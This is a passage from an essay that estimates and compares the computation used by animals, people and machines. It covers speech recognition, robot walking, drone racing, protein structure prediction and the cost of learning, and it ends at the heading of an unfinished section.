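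People can follow one voice in a crowded room, an ability called the cocktail party effect. They use the direction of the sound, which they judge by comparing what reaches each ear, along with the pitch of the voice and the movement of the speaker's lips. A speech recogniser usually gets one audio channel and no video.

Radford and colleagues tested Whisper on the same set of meetings recorded in two ways. Its error rate was 16.9% with a microphone on each person's head, and 36.4% with a single microphone further away, which picked up everyone and the room's echo. Newer systems do better on meetings, but Cohere Transcribe still has an error rate of 8.2% on them, over six times its rate on clean audiobooks. It also doesn't label who is speaking, according to Cohere's documentation. These results don't include human scores on the same meetings, so they don't show how far ahead people are.

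A system can handle overlapping voices by separating them first, then running the recogniser on each. If the separator uses as much computation as one run of the recogniser, three talkers require four runs' worth. For Cohere Transcribe, that is 2e11 FLOP per second of audio, which lowers the compute ratio from 400 to 100. The separator could easily use more, because it has to produce sound in full detail and so can't shorten the sequence as an encoder does.

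Separation can also damage the speech. De Oliveira and colleagues ran their noisy clips through five programs that remove background noise, and all five made the words harder to recognise. Parakeet's accuracy fell from 95.0% to between 73% and 90%, and people's fell from 85.6% to between 69% and 81%. Programs that separate voices may well have the same problem.

Another approach uses less computation: run the encoder once on the mixed sound and have the decoder write out each person's words in turn. Cohere Transcribe's decoder uses only about 1.6e9 FLOP per second of speech, so two more talkers would add about 7% to the total. But the encoder would have to keep track of three voices at once, and it would probably need to be larger to do that as well as a person. We don't know how much larger, so matching people at a crowded table could take anywhere from slightly more computation than transcribing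 one voice to many times as much.

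## Walking, running and flying

A legged robot needs very little computation to balance and walk, but far more to see where it is going, plan a movement or use its hands. Any comparison with an animal depends on which of these tasks we count.

### How a robot walks

Most recent walking robots use a small neural network as a controller. Many times a second, the network receives the angle and speed of every joint, how fast the body is turning, the direction of gravity, the speed the operator wants and its own previous output. It produces a target angle for each joint.

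A simpler rule turns each target into a force. *Racing a Wheeled Quadruped* (2026) gives it as:

**torque = Kp × (target angle − angle) + Kd × (target speed − speed)**

Kp sets the stiffness and Kd sets the damping, so the joint behaves like a spring with a shock absorber. The rule takes five operations per joint, so updating 12 joints 200 times a second takes 12,000 FLOP/s.

Engineers train the network by trial and error in a simulator, where falls do no damage. The robot scores points for moving as requested and loses them for mistakes such as hitting the ground with its body, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. *SleepWalking* (2026) describes a controller that learned this way, without vision, on simulated slopes, rough ground and stairs with steps up to 25 cm high.

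One such network, the controller in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026), has about 45 inputs, three layers of 128 nodes and 12 outputs. That makes 45 × 128 + 128 × 128 + 128 × 128 + 128 × 12, or about 40,000 weights. At two FLOP per weight, it uses about 80,000 FLOP per step, or 4e6 FLOP/s at 50 steps a second.

Layers of 512, 256 and 128 nodes are more common. A network with these layers and the wheeled robot's 53 inputs and 16 outputs has about 193,000 weights. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) used layers of the same sizes to control a Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot. The network trained at 50 steps a second, but the robot moved more steadily when the network ran at 100.

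Other controllers are smaller or larger. *Control of Microrobots with Reinforcement Learning under On-Device Compute Constraints* (2025) uses just two layers, of 128 and 64 nodes. The *SleepWalking* network has a memory of recent steps, which helps a robot that can't see the terrain. *Learning Perceptive Platform Adaptive Locomotion Controllers for Quadrupedal Robots* (2026) adds a second network that estimates quantities the controller needs. The table uses an assumed input of about 250 numbers for each of these two networks, most of them describing the terrain.

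| Controller | Weights | Steps per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microrobot | 12,000 | 120 | 3e6 |
| Small four-legged controller | 40,000 | 50 | 4e6 |
| Unitree Go1 | 190,000 | 100 | 4e7 |
| Four-legged, with memory but no vision | 470,000 | 50 | 5e7 |
| Four-legged, with terrain information | 570,000 | 100 | 1e8 |
| SONIC, a humanoid controller | up to 42 million | 50 (assumed) | up to 4e9 |

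SONIC is larger because it does more than walk. Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained it to imitate recordings of people walking, dancing, crawling and gesturing. In simulation, a version with 1.2 million parameters succeeded on 98.0% of movements that weren't in its training data, and one with 42 million succeeded on 99.6%. As with image classifiers, most of the extra computation went toward removing the last few errors. On a real Unitree G1 humanoid, SONIC completed 123 of 124 movements.

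A separate planning network turns a command such as "walk left" into the next 0.8 to 2.4 seconds of movement. It takes about 12 milliseconds on a Jetson Orin, a computer small enough for a robot to carry, and runs up to ten times a second. If the Orin can do about 1e13 FLOP/s, planning uses at most 1.2e12 FLOP/s. Even a tenth of that would be nearly 30 times what the largest SONIC controller uses. The table also leaves out the computation needed to turn camera images into a description of the terrain.

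### Stepping without a brain

Mammals don't need a brain to produce the basic rhythm of walking. After surgeons cut a cat's spinal cord, its hind legs can still step on a moving treadmill with practice and some support, and they step faster when the belt speeds up.

Circuits called central pattern generators produce the rhythm of walking. In the simplest account, one group of neurons bends the leg and another straightens it, and the active group suppresses the other. As the first group's activity fades, the second takes over, so the leg steps without a separate command for each movement. Sensors in the leg adjust the timing. The brain starts and stops the rhythm, sets its speed, keeps the animal upright and chooses where the feet land.

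The brain's contribution is hard to measure, partly because of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that coordinates movement. The human cerebellum has about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons but only a tenth of its mass. Most of those neurons are tiny and receive about four inputs each. The cerebellum's roughly 15 million Purkinje cells, which carry the output of its outer layer, receive up to 200,000 each. Together, these inputs add up to about 3e12 synapses, or 0.3% to 3% of the brain's total.

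The cerebellum's share of the brain's computation could therefore be 80%, 10% or about 1%, depending on whether we measure it by neurons, mass or synapses. The cerebellum also does more than control walking, and a few people born with almost no cerebellum have still learned to walk, though late and unsteadily. A reasonable central guess is that steady walking uses 1% of the brain's computation, with a range of 0.1% to 10%.

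### A cat and a fly

A cat's brain weighs about 30 grams and a human brain about 1,400. Scaling down the central human estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s by mass gives 2e13 FLOP/s for the cat, and 1% of that is 2e11. The Go1's controller uses 4e7 FLOP/s, so the compute ratio is 5,000. With the same allowances for error as in chess, the ratio ranges from about 25 to 1 million.

This ratio covers only steady walking over moderately uneven ground. A cat can also run along a fence and land on its feet, and the Go1's controller can do neither.

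A fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons in its brain and about 20,000 in its nerve cord, which works much like a spinal cord. We can apply the compute estimates for neurons and synapses that Carlsmith used for people, as Shor did for the bee. At 1e4 FLOP/s per neuron, plus a little for the synapses, the nerve cord needs about 2e8 FLOP/s. That is only 5 times as much as the robot's controller uses, with a range of roughly 0.04 to 700 times. Neurons that drive the legs fire much more often than this calculation assumes, so the central estimate may be too low.

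The cat's ratio is a thousand times the fly's, although both animals walk. Part of the gap may come from how mammals control force. One calf muscle in a cat has nearly 300 motor neurons, the cells that make muscles contract, while a fly's entire front leg has about 70. A mammal pulls harder by activating more of these cells, whereas a robot sends more current to a motor and so needs only one number per joint. Counting the cat's extra neurons as computation makes the robot's software look more efficient than it is.

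The cat's figure also depends on a guess about how much of its brain to include, because the brain does many things besides walking. The fly's figure doesn't depend on such a guess, because it includes the whole nerve cord. If walking uses only 0.1% of the cat's brain, the cat's ratio falls to 500.

### Control that the body provides

An animal's body does some of the work we might otherwise credit to its nervous system. In the late 1980s, the engineer Tad McGeer built a pair of legs that could walk down a gentle slope with no motor or computer. Their weight and shape made each leg swing forward at the right moment. People's legs also swing partly like pendulums.

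Muscles help an animal cope with uneven ground. When a runner steps into a shallow hole, the muscles start to resist the unexpected stretch at once, while even the fastest leg reflex takes about 30 milliseconds. Tendons store energy as the foot lands and return it at push-off. The robot's joint rule imitates the springiness of muscle, but the robot has to measure each joint and calculate a new force hundreds of times a second.

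A fruit fly's flight muscles reduce the computation its nervous system has to do, because they keep the wings beating without a nerve signal for every stroke. The wings beat about 200 times a second, but each of the main flight muscles receives nerve signals only about 5 to 10 times a second. These muscles work in opposing pairs, and each one contracts when the other stretches it. The nervous system mainly has to adjust the power and operate the small muscles that steer.

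The kind of control a movement needs also depends on its size and speed, which determine whether momentum, friction, springiness or gravity matters most (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026, *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*). An insect's light leg tends to stop when its muscles stop pulling, but a horse's leg keeps swinging, so the horse has to brake it in time.

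These features reduce the number of operations the animal needs. The same nervous system would probably need more operations to control a robot's rigid limbs, and the compute ratio would rise. Slow nerves increase the number of operations an animal needs. Signals from a person's foot take tens of milliseconds to reach the brain, so the brain has to predict where the foot will be. A robot's wires have almost no delay, so its controller can skip much of that prediction.

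### Drone racing

Drone racing allows a more direct test, because people and computers can fly nearly the same aircraft around the same track. A human pilot wears a headset that shows the view from a camera on the drone.

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, an AI drone pilot that won 15 of 25 races against three human champions in 2022. Its best time was half a second faster than any of theirs. Swift could sense its own acceleration, which a pilot on the ground can't feel, and it reacted in 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for expert pilots. But the human pilots' cameras refreshed four times as often as Swift's. Eight of Swift's ten losses came from collisions, four with the other drone and four with a gate.

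Swift's developers had used an external tracking system to collect training data on the track. The organisers of a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 banned such help. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning drone, from Delft University of Technology, which then beat three world champions in a knockout tournament. It flew two laps through 11 gates in 16.6 seconds, while the best human time in the tournament was 19.1 seconds. None of the champions has a finishing time for the race against the drone, and the drone has none for the final. The 2.5-second gap is therefore better evidence of the drone's speed than its three wins.

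The network that steers this drone has 24 inputs, three layers of 64 nodes and 4 outputs, one for each motor, for a total of about 10,000 weights. It runs 500 times a second, so it uses 1e7 FLOP/s, less than the Go1 uses to walk. It fits on a 480 MHz chip, about as fast as the one that ran Kroko's speech recogniser.

Finding the gates takes an estimated 6,000 times as much computation as steering through them. A second network, running on a Jetson Orin NX, marks the gates in 90 pictures a second, each 384 by 384 pixels. If its first layers have four channels, and the number doubles each time the grid halves, it needs about 7e8 FLOP per picture, or 6e10 FLOP/s. The channel numbers are a guess, so these estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten.

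The drone already saves computation by predicting where the next two gates will appear and cropping the picture around them. Cropping detected 36% more gate corners than shrinking the whole picture to the same size.

If a pilot uses a tenth of the brain to race, that is 1e14 FLOP/s, about 1,700 times as much as the drone uses. But a bee's whole brain uses about 1.3e10 FLOP/s by Shor's estimate, a fifth of what the drone uses.

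| Comparison | Animal FLOP/s | Machine FLOP/s | Compute ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Go1, walking | 2e11 | 4e7 | 5,000 | 25 to 1 million |
| Fly's nerve cord and Go1, walking | 2e8 | 4e7 | 5 | 0.04 to 700 |
| Pilot and drone, racing | 1e14 | 6e10 | 1,700 | 6 to 470,000 |
| Bee and drone, flying by sight | 1.3e10 | 6e10 | 0.2 | 0.001 to 40 |

The bee's range extends well above 1, so we can't be sure that it uses less computation than the drone. But the bee has a harder task. The drone has a map of the track and looks only for square gates of a known size, whereas a bee finds its way to flowers and home again, avoids branches and lands. The drone is faster, at up to 100 km/h, but it uses most of its computation for vision that is probably much narrower than a bee's.

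AI hasn't permanently overtaken people at drone racing, either. In January 2026, the pilot MinChan Kim beat an autonomous drone from the Abu Dhabi team TII Racing by five heats to four, according to Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*. The autonomous drone had flown the championship's fastest autonomous lap, 12.03 seconds, according to the news agency Bernama. It lost the last heat when it hit a gate and couldn't recover. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the team, said that Kim's drone had also fallen during the contest but could carry on.

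### Robots that outrun people

Humanoid robots became much faster between 2025 and 2026. According to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026), only six teams finished Beijing's first robot half marathon in 2025, all in more than two and a half hours. A year later, the winning robot steered itself and finished in 50 minutes 26 seconds. The human record is 57 minutes 20 seconds.

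Robots also beat people over shorter distances. Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* reports that a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds in August 2026, nearly a second faster than Bolt's record of 9.58 seconds. The robot also ran 400 metres in 38.15 seconds and cleared 2.88 metres in a standing high jump, according to Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'* (2026).

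Race times are poor evidence about computation because they depend heavily on motors, joints and batteries. SONIC gives a rough idea of how much computation a versatile humanoid controller needs. If a person uses 1% of the brain to move, that is 1e13 FLOP/s, about 2,400 times as much as SONIC's largest version uses. If SONIC's planner uses as much computation as its computer allows, the ratio falls to about 8. Neither ratio is a fair comparison yet, because SONIC doesn't move as well as a person overall.

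Stopping is one weakness. The day before the final, Tiangong Ultra finished a run in 8.86 seconds, then hit the padded barrier at the finish and fell. ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026) quotes robotics professor Dennis Hong as saying that the harder questions are whether robots can stop safely, notice unexpected obstacles and recover from mistakes.

### What robots can't yet match

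Rough ground is difficult because a robot has to put its feet in the right place. On the real G1, SONIC's feet were off target by an average of 54 millimetres, compared with 29 in simulation. Its upper body was off by 22 millimetres, almost the same as in simulation. Luo and colleagues also removed stair climbing from the training recordings because the robot couldn't physically do it in their setup. Four-legged robots climb stairs more easily, but a goat on a cliff also has to judge whether each rock will hold before it steps.

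Recovery is harder to train than steady movement, because there are many ways to go wrong. SONIC can get up from the ground, but it may still lose its balance during very fast movements. The Delft drone had no way to avoid other aircraft, so it crashed into one in a four-drone race. *On Your Own* (2025) lists safe racing between people and several robots as an open problem.

Animals also adapt to injury. A dog that loses a leg can usually walk on the other three within days, and an insect changes its gait almost at once. Engineers have built robots that find a new gait within minutes of damage, but an ordinary controller may fail if the damage is unlike anything in its training. An animal's body also heals many injuries, while a robot can't repair a broken motor through computation.

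Robots now use energy more efficiently to move. Krywko reports in *Watch a robot dog run a marathon faster than the average human* that a four-legged robot ran a full marathon in 4 hours 19 minutes 52 seconds on one battery charge. But robots can still use far more power than animals for computation. A bee's brain weighs about a milligram, so if it uses as much power per gram as a human brain, it runs on about 14 microwatts. The Delft drone's computer, an Orin NX, draws 10 to 25 watts, roughly a million times as much.

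The largest gap between robots and people may be in how well they use their hands. Luo and colleagues connected SONIC to GR00T N1.5, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Across five tasks, such as putting an apple on a plate, the robot succeeded 75% of the time. It succeeded 60% of the time when it had to pick up a soda can, carry it to a bin, open the lid with a foot pedal and drop the can in. Most adults would rarely fail at any of these tasks.

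GR00T N1.5 has about 3 billion parameters. If it processes 300 tokens for each decision and makes three decisions a second, it uses 2 × 3e9 × 300 × 3, or 5.4e12 FLOP/s. That is over a thousand times as much as SONIC's largest controller uses. If a person uses a tenth of the brain for the same job, that takes 1e14 FLOP/s, only about 20 times as much as the model uses. A robot that handled unfamiliar objects as reliably as a person might well need a larger model, which would reduce that advantage further.

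## Protein structure

Proteins carry out most of the tasks in living cells, from digesting food to contracting muscles. Each is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 kinds. A typical chain is a few hundred amino acids long. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein can do. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids from DNA quite easily, but measuring the shape is slow, so for decades they wanted a program that could predict it.

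For many proteins, the sequence is enough to determine the shape. The biochemist Christian Anfinsen unfolded an enzyme with chemicals, and when he removed them, it refolded and worked again. Some proteins need other molecules to keep them from tangling, but the cell stores no plan of the finished shape.

In 1969 Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein could not find its folded shape by trying every possible one. If each link in a chain of 100 amino acids could take only three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5e47, possible shapes. Trying them all at 1e13 shapes a second would take about 1e27 years, yet real proteins fold in anything from microseconds to minutes. They can do this because physical forces guide the search. Oily amino acids tend to end up inside the protein, away from water, others attract or repel their neighbours, and moves that lower the chain's energy tend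 to bring it closer to its final shape.

A compute ratio is hard to form for protein folding because a protein folds by physics, much as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl. No part of the cell processes information to work out the shape, as a brain does to recognise a face. The machine's computation is easier to count than the biological side of the ratio, which could be the molecule itself, a simulation of its physics, evolution or a human expert.

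### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a structure

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's structure without simulating folding. It starts by searching databases for proteins related to the target (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*). The largest database covers 2.2 billion sequences. The program lines up the related sequences in a grid, called a multiple sequence alignment, with one protein per row and one position in the chain per column.

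*Classifying Metamorphic versus Single-Fold Proteins with Statistical Learning and AlphaFold2* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of information in this grid. A pattern that recurs in many rows often marks a common piece of structure, such as a flat sheet. Changes that occur together can show which parts of the chain touch. For example, if proteins with an unusually bulky amino acid at position 20 also tend to have an unusually small one at position 90, the two positions are probably neighbours in the folded shape, because the smaller amino acid makes room for the bulkier one.

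The network keeps one table for the alignment and another for every pair of residues (the amino acids in the chain), and updates both in 48 successive blocks. Each block uses correlations in the alignment to update the pair table, then adjusts that table by comparing residues three at a time: if A is close to B and B is close to C, A can't be far from C. A final module treats each residue as a separate piece with a position and a direction. It starts with all the pieces at the same point and moves them into place. The whole network runs four times, and each run after the first takes the previous result as an extra input.

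Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *FastFold*, give the size of the tables and about 1.8 million weights for each block. For a protein of 256 residues and an alignment of 512 rows, one block needs:

| Part of the work | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment weights | 2 × 1.2e6 × 512 × 256 | 3.1e11 |
| Comparing entries in the alignment | 4 × 256 × 512 × 256 × (256 + 512) | 1.0e11 |
| Updating pairs from the alignment | 2 × 1,024 × 512 × 256², plus weights | 9e10 |
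| Pair weights | 2 × 4.9e5 × 256² | 6e10 |
| Comparing pairs in threes | 12 × 128 × 256³ | 3e10 |
| **Total** | | **5.9e11** |

Forty-eight blocks need 2.8e13 FLOP. *SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports 3.1e13 FLOP for one pass through the network, measured with an automatic counter. That figure is slightly higher because the table leaves out the layers before and after the blocks. Four passes take about 1.2e14 FLOP.

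Running times are consistent with this. In *Using the Whole Slice*, Pazienza and El Bani (2026) measured 0.47 seconds for one pass on a 118-residue protein with a Google TPU v5e chip. The same formulas give about 1.1e13 FLOP for that protein, or roughly 11% of what the chip could do in that time at peak speed.

The total is higher if we count every run. Jumper and colleagues run five versions of the network and keep the most confident answer, which takes 6e14 FLOP. In the CASP14 competition, they also repeated most of the work eight times with different samples of the alignment, for a total of about 5e15 FLOP. They later found that the repeats barely improved accuracy. These figures exclude the database search, which adds 1.4e14 operations if eight processor cores each run at 1e10 operations a second for half an hour.

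The competition, CASP, is a blind test in which the organisers send out sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have solved but not released. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* notes that they choose harder proteins than a random sample. In 2020 AlphaFold 2's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best group's median error was 2.8 ångströms. On 3,144 newer protein chains with no close match in the training data, AlphaFold 2's median error was 1.46 ångströms.

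### The molecule itself

A protein folds in far less time, and with far less energy, than AlphaFold 2 takes to predict its structure. The fastest proteins fold in microseconds. Wang and colleagues timed AlphaFold 2 at 8 seconds for 256 residues on an H100 chip, which comes to 5,600 joules at the chip's full 700 watts. Folding typically releases free energy, roughly 7e-20 joules per molecule. The cell does use energy to build the chain, but only about 1e-16 joules for 256 residues.

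But these numbers can't sensibly be converted into operations. The program produces coordinates that a biologist can read, whereas folding produces one molecule in the right shape. Someone still has to measure that molecule to get its coordinates.

### Simulating the physics

A molecular dynamics simulation does have a count. It calculates the force on every atom from the atoms around it, moves each atom slightly, and repeats. The steps have to be very short, about 2.5 femtoseconds (2.5e-15 seconds), because atoms vibrate so fast. The total is:

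**FLOP = time steps × atoms × operations per atom**

The longest early simulations came from Anton, a supercomputer that D. E. Shaw Research built only for molecular dynamics. *Millisecond-Scale Molecular Dynamics Simulations on Anton* reports a simulation of a small protein, BPTI, that covered 1,031 microseconds, a hundred times longer than the previous record. Anton simulated a little over 15 microseconds a day, so this run took about two months.

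Shaw and colleagues also timed an ordinary processor core, which took 88.5 milliseconds to simulate one step of a system of about 23,600 atoms. The core can do at most about 2.1e10 FLOP/s, so it used no more than 1.9e9 FLOP, or about 80,000 per atom. For a lower estimate, I counted the pairs of atoms within 9 ångströms of each other, which number about 150 per atom if each pair is counted once. At 50 operations per pair, they take 7,500 operations, which is 64% of the work, so the total is about 12,000 per atom. The geometric mean of the two estimates is 31,000, so the table uses 3e4.

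| Simulation | Time steps | Atoms, with water | FLOP | Divided by AlphaFold 2's 1.2e14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPTI on Anton, 1,031 microseconds | 4.1e11 | 20,000 (assumed) | 2.5e20 | – |
| 256 residues, folding in 1 millisecond | 4e11 | 50,000 (assumed) | 6e20 | 5 million |
| 256 residues, folding in 1 second | 4e14 | 50,000 (assumed) | 6e23 | 5 billion |

BPTI has no ratio because it is a smaller protein and the simulation followed it after it had folded. Uncertainty in the operations per atom alone could make the other two rows wrong by a factor of three, but how long the protein takes to fold affects them far more.

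An unfolded chain spends most of that time changing shape at random until it reaches a shape from which it can fold. *When fast is better* estimates that the transition from there to the folded state takes only a few microseconds. Simulating 5 microseconds of the 256-residue protein would still need 3e18 FLOP, 25,000 times as much as AlphaFold 2. To simulate only the transition, a researcher would also have to know in advance the shape from which it starts.

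Newer hardware runs such simulations faster but still performs most of the operations. In *Anton 3*, Shaw and Moraes describe a machine that takes a day to simulate 100 microseconds of a million-atom system. At that rate, simulating a protein that folds in one second would take about 27 years, though a smaller system would run faster.

The simulation may also get the wrong answer. A folded protein is often only slightly more stable than an unfolded one, so a small error in the formula for the forces can make the wrong shape the most stable, as *Systematic Validation of Protein Force Fields against Experimental Data* explains. A ratio of 5 million therefore compares AlphaFold 2 with a method that might be less accurate.

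I don't think all those operations should count as computation done by the molecule, because the same rule would give absurd results for a chip. A gram of silicon contains about 2e22 atoms. At 3e4 operations per atom, simulating a one-gram chip for a single 2.5-femtosecond step would take 6e26 FLOP, which is on the scale of the largest AI training runs. Nobody would say that the chip itself performs that many operations in that time. The number of operations needed to simulate an object depends on the simulation method and is a poor measure of how much useful computation the object does.

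### Evolution and human experts

This section gives no computation figure for evolution because evolution never had to predict a protein's shape from its sequence. Organisms whose proteins folded and worked tended to survive, and their descendants' sequences preserve traces of which changes the structure could tolerate. Any computation attributed to evolution as a whole should be counted as learning, not as part of a single prediction.

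We can measure how much the evolutionary record helps, though. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy fell substantially when the alignment had fewer than about 30 sequences, while going beyond 100 helped only a little. When they removed two databases rich in sequences from soil, seawater and other environments, the average score fell by 6.1 points out of 100. Most proteins' scores hardly changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points. They suspect that the network needs the alignment to find the rough shape but depends on it much less to refine that shape.

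Determining one protein structure in the laboratory takes human experts months to years, according to Jumper and colleagues. A year of full-time work is 7.2e6 seconds, so a brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s performs 7e21 FLOP, or 60 million times as many as AlphaFold 2. But this ratio compares different tasks, because AlphaFold 2 predicts the structure, while the expert spends the year measuring it by purifying the protein, growing crystals and analysing data from X-rays or electron microscopes. Those measurements also supplied the structures that AlphaFold 2 learned from.

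Playing Foldit, an online game from 2008, is closer to prediction. Players bend a protein chain on the screen to improve its score, and in 2011 their model of an enzyme from a monkey virus helped researchers solve the enzyme's structure. If a player works on a protein for 40 hours and uses a tenth of the brain, that is 1.4e19 FLOP, about 120,000 times AlphaFold 2's total. The game also helps the player by calculating the score after every move.

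People also don't usually reach the same accuracy. *Structural Models for Roseolovirus U20 And U21* notes that AlphaFold 2 beat both the human-assisted and the purely automatic groups at CASP in 2020. The ratio at equal accuracy might therefore be even higher, but it would be about as uninformative as the ratio for adding six-digit numbers.

### Predicting from a single sequence

Some newer predictors don't need an alignment because they use a protein language model, which learns by filling in hidden amino acids in an enormous number of sequences. These predictors still rely on the evolutionary record, but most of the computation needed to extract information from it happens during training rather than during each prediction. Biohub, a research institute in California, trained its latest language model, ESMC, on about 2.8 billion sequences.

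Wang and colleagues compared several predictors by TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the predicted shape overlaps the real one. CAMEO22 is a set of fairly ordinary proteins, and the CASP14 set comes from the harder 2020 competition. The FLOP are for 256 residues and include every pass, plus 1.5e12 for the language model where there is one:

| Predictor | Input | FLOP | CAMEO22 | CASP14 |
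|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Alignment | 1.2e14 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| ESMFold | One sequence | 1.5e13 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | One sequence | 6.9e14 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | One sequence | 3.5e13 | 0.80 | 0.61 |

ESMFold nearly matches AlphaFold 2 on the ordinary proteins with an eighth of the computation, but it falls well behind on the hard ones.

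SimpleFold, from Apple, starts with randomly placed atoms and gradually moves them into position. By default, its larger version uses more than five times as much computation as AlphaFold 2 for this protein, although Wang and colleagues present SimpleFold as far more efficient. A single pass takes only 1.4e12 FLOP, compared with 3.1e13 for AlphaFold 2, but SimpleFold makes 500 passes and AlphaFold 2 makes four. The gap closes for longer chains because the number of three-way comparisons in AlphaFold 2 grows so quickly, and at 1,024 residues the two take the same time. SimpleFold also learned mostly from structures that other AI systems had predicted, so some of its accuracy depends on their computation.

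Biohub's ESMFold2, released in May 2026, narrows the gap between predicting from single sequences and predicting from alignments. It also predicts how several proteins fit together, which is harder than folding one chain. Tamarind Bio's *ESMFold2 and ESM-C* reports that the model gets 71% of protein pairs right from single sequences and 77% with alignments. Its language model has 6 billion parameters, so reading 256 residues takes about 3e12 FLOP, not counting the part that builds the structure. Biohub has used ESMFold2 to predict 1.1 billion structures. In *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026), computational biologist Martin Steinegger says he wants to know how well it predicts proteins very different from known ones, which the first ESMFold predicted poorly.

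The most accurate systems still rely on alignments and extra computation. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026), a report from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, describes the system of the team that came first for single chains at the latest CASP, in November 2026. The system gathers additional evolutionary information, runs several predictors side by side and selects the best structure.

General-purpose language models have only begun to predict protein structures. *Calpha* (2026) connects one with 9 billion parameters to the part of SimpleFold that builds structures, with help from a protein language model. The combined system can predict the structures of single chains, though it does worse on long ones. The training lowered the general-purpose model's score on a general knowledge test from 77.4% to 70.3%.

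### What the prediction leaves out

By August 2026, DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team. Randolph's *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* describes the team's task, predicting a protein's final shape, as largely accomplished. The final shape is only part of what a simulation can provide.

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final structure but doesn't reveal how the protein folds. It produces intermediate structures along the way, and for ORF8, a difficult coronavirus protein, it rearranged them several times before reaching the final one. These intermediates are steps in a calculation and needn't resemble anything the molecule does. *Principles and Overview of Sampling Methods for Modeling Macromolecular Structure and Dynamics* treats the folding process and the final structure as separate problems for this reason.

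Folded proteins also move, and many must move to function. Wang and colleagues compared predictors with simulations of 82 proteins. The variation in AlphaFold 2's predictions for each protein had a correlation of only 0.10 with how much the protein moved in simulation. The correlation was 0.44 for SimpleFold and 0.48 for a version of AlphaFold 2 retrained on simulations. Some proteins switch between two very different folds, and others have long stretches that never settle into a fixed shape, so a single set of coordinates can't describe them properly.

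AI also saves less computation when it predicts a protein's motion. In the test, each predictor generated 250 shapes per protein. For a protein of 256 residues, this takes SimpleFold's larger version about 1.7e17 FLOP at 500 passes per shape. The simulations in the test covered about 300 nanoseconds per protein, which takes 1.8e17 FLOP for a system of 50,000 atoms. SimpleFold used about as much computation as the simulation but reproduced the motion only roughly.

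### A shortcut past the physics

Protein structure doesn't belong among the brain comparisons. The two ratios we can calculate for people are for laboratory work and a puzzle game, and the ratio of 5 million to 5 billion uses a simulation's computation as its numerator instead of an organism's. Averaging that last ratio with those for vision or speech would make AI look far more efficient than the evidence warrants.

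AlphaFold shows that a program can sometimes predict the result of a physical process with millions of times less computation than it takes to simulate the process. To learn to do this, it needed about 100,000 measured protein structures and billions of related sequences. It works best where such data is plentiful and the protein has a single shape.

Simulating the brain's cells in detail may likewise take far more computation than doing what they do. The protein example makes this more plausible, but we can't use it to estimate how large the difference would be.

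## The computation and data needed to learn an ability

The ratios for chess, vision, speech and movement compare only the computation needed to use an ability. For learning, the ratio is the computation a brain performs while its owner grows up and practises, divided by the machine's training compute.

### A human lifetime and the largest training runs

A billion seconds is about 32 years. Over that time, a brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s performs:

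**1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP**

The age we choose hardly matters, since even at 64 the total is only twice as high. The brain's rate matters far more, and Carlsmith's range for it gives a lifetime total anywhere from 1e22 to 1e26. The total also includes everything else a brain does in those years, such as controlling sleep and breathing and using the abilities it already has. A brain learns while it does these other things, so nobody can separate out the operations that go into learning.

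The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was for Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in 2025, and it took about 5e26 FLOP. Dividing the person's 1e24 FLOP by 5e26 gives a compute ratio of 0.002, so the machine used about 500 times as much computation as the person. The ratio ranges from 0.00002 to 0.2. Even if the brain runs at 1e17 FLOP/s, the machine used more.

Grok 4 is one of a growing number of models trained with more than 1e26 FLOP. The first was Grok 3, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 by the start of 2027. Training compute for leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. One more year of that growth after Grok 4 would give a training run of 2.5e27 FLOP and a ratio of 0.0004. Developers often keep their training compute private, so such a run may already have happened.

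In 2020, training GPT-3 still took less computation than the lifetime figure, about a third as much. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which required 6 × 1.75e11 × 3e11, or about 3e23 FLOP. However, it could do much less than an adult.

Today's models don't match a person's abilities closely either. They can answer questions in more languages and subjects than anyone could study, but they fall well short of people at understanding a scene. Developers also use more training compute than they need to reach a given ability, because a small model trained on extra text can equal a larger one and uses less compute each time it runs. This extra training accounts for part of the factor of 500.

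### Learning a single skill

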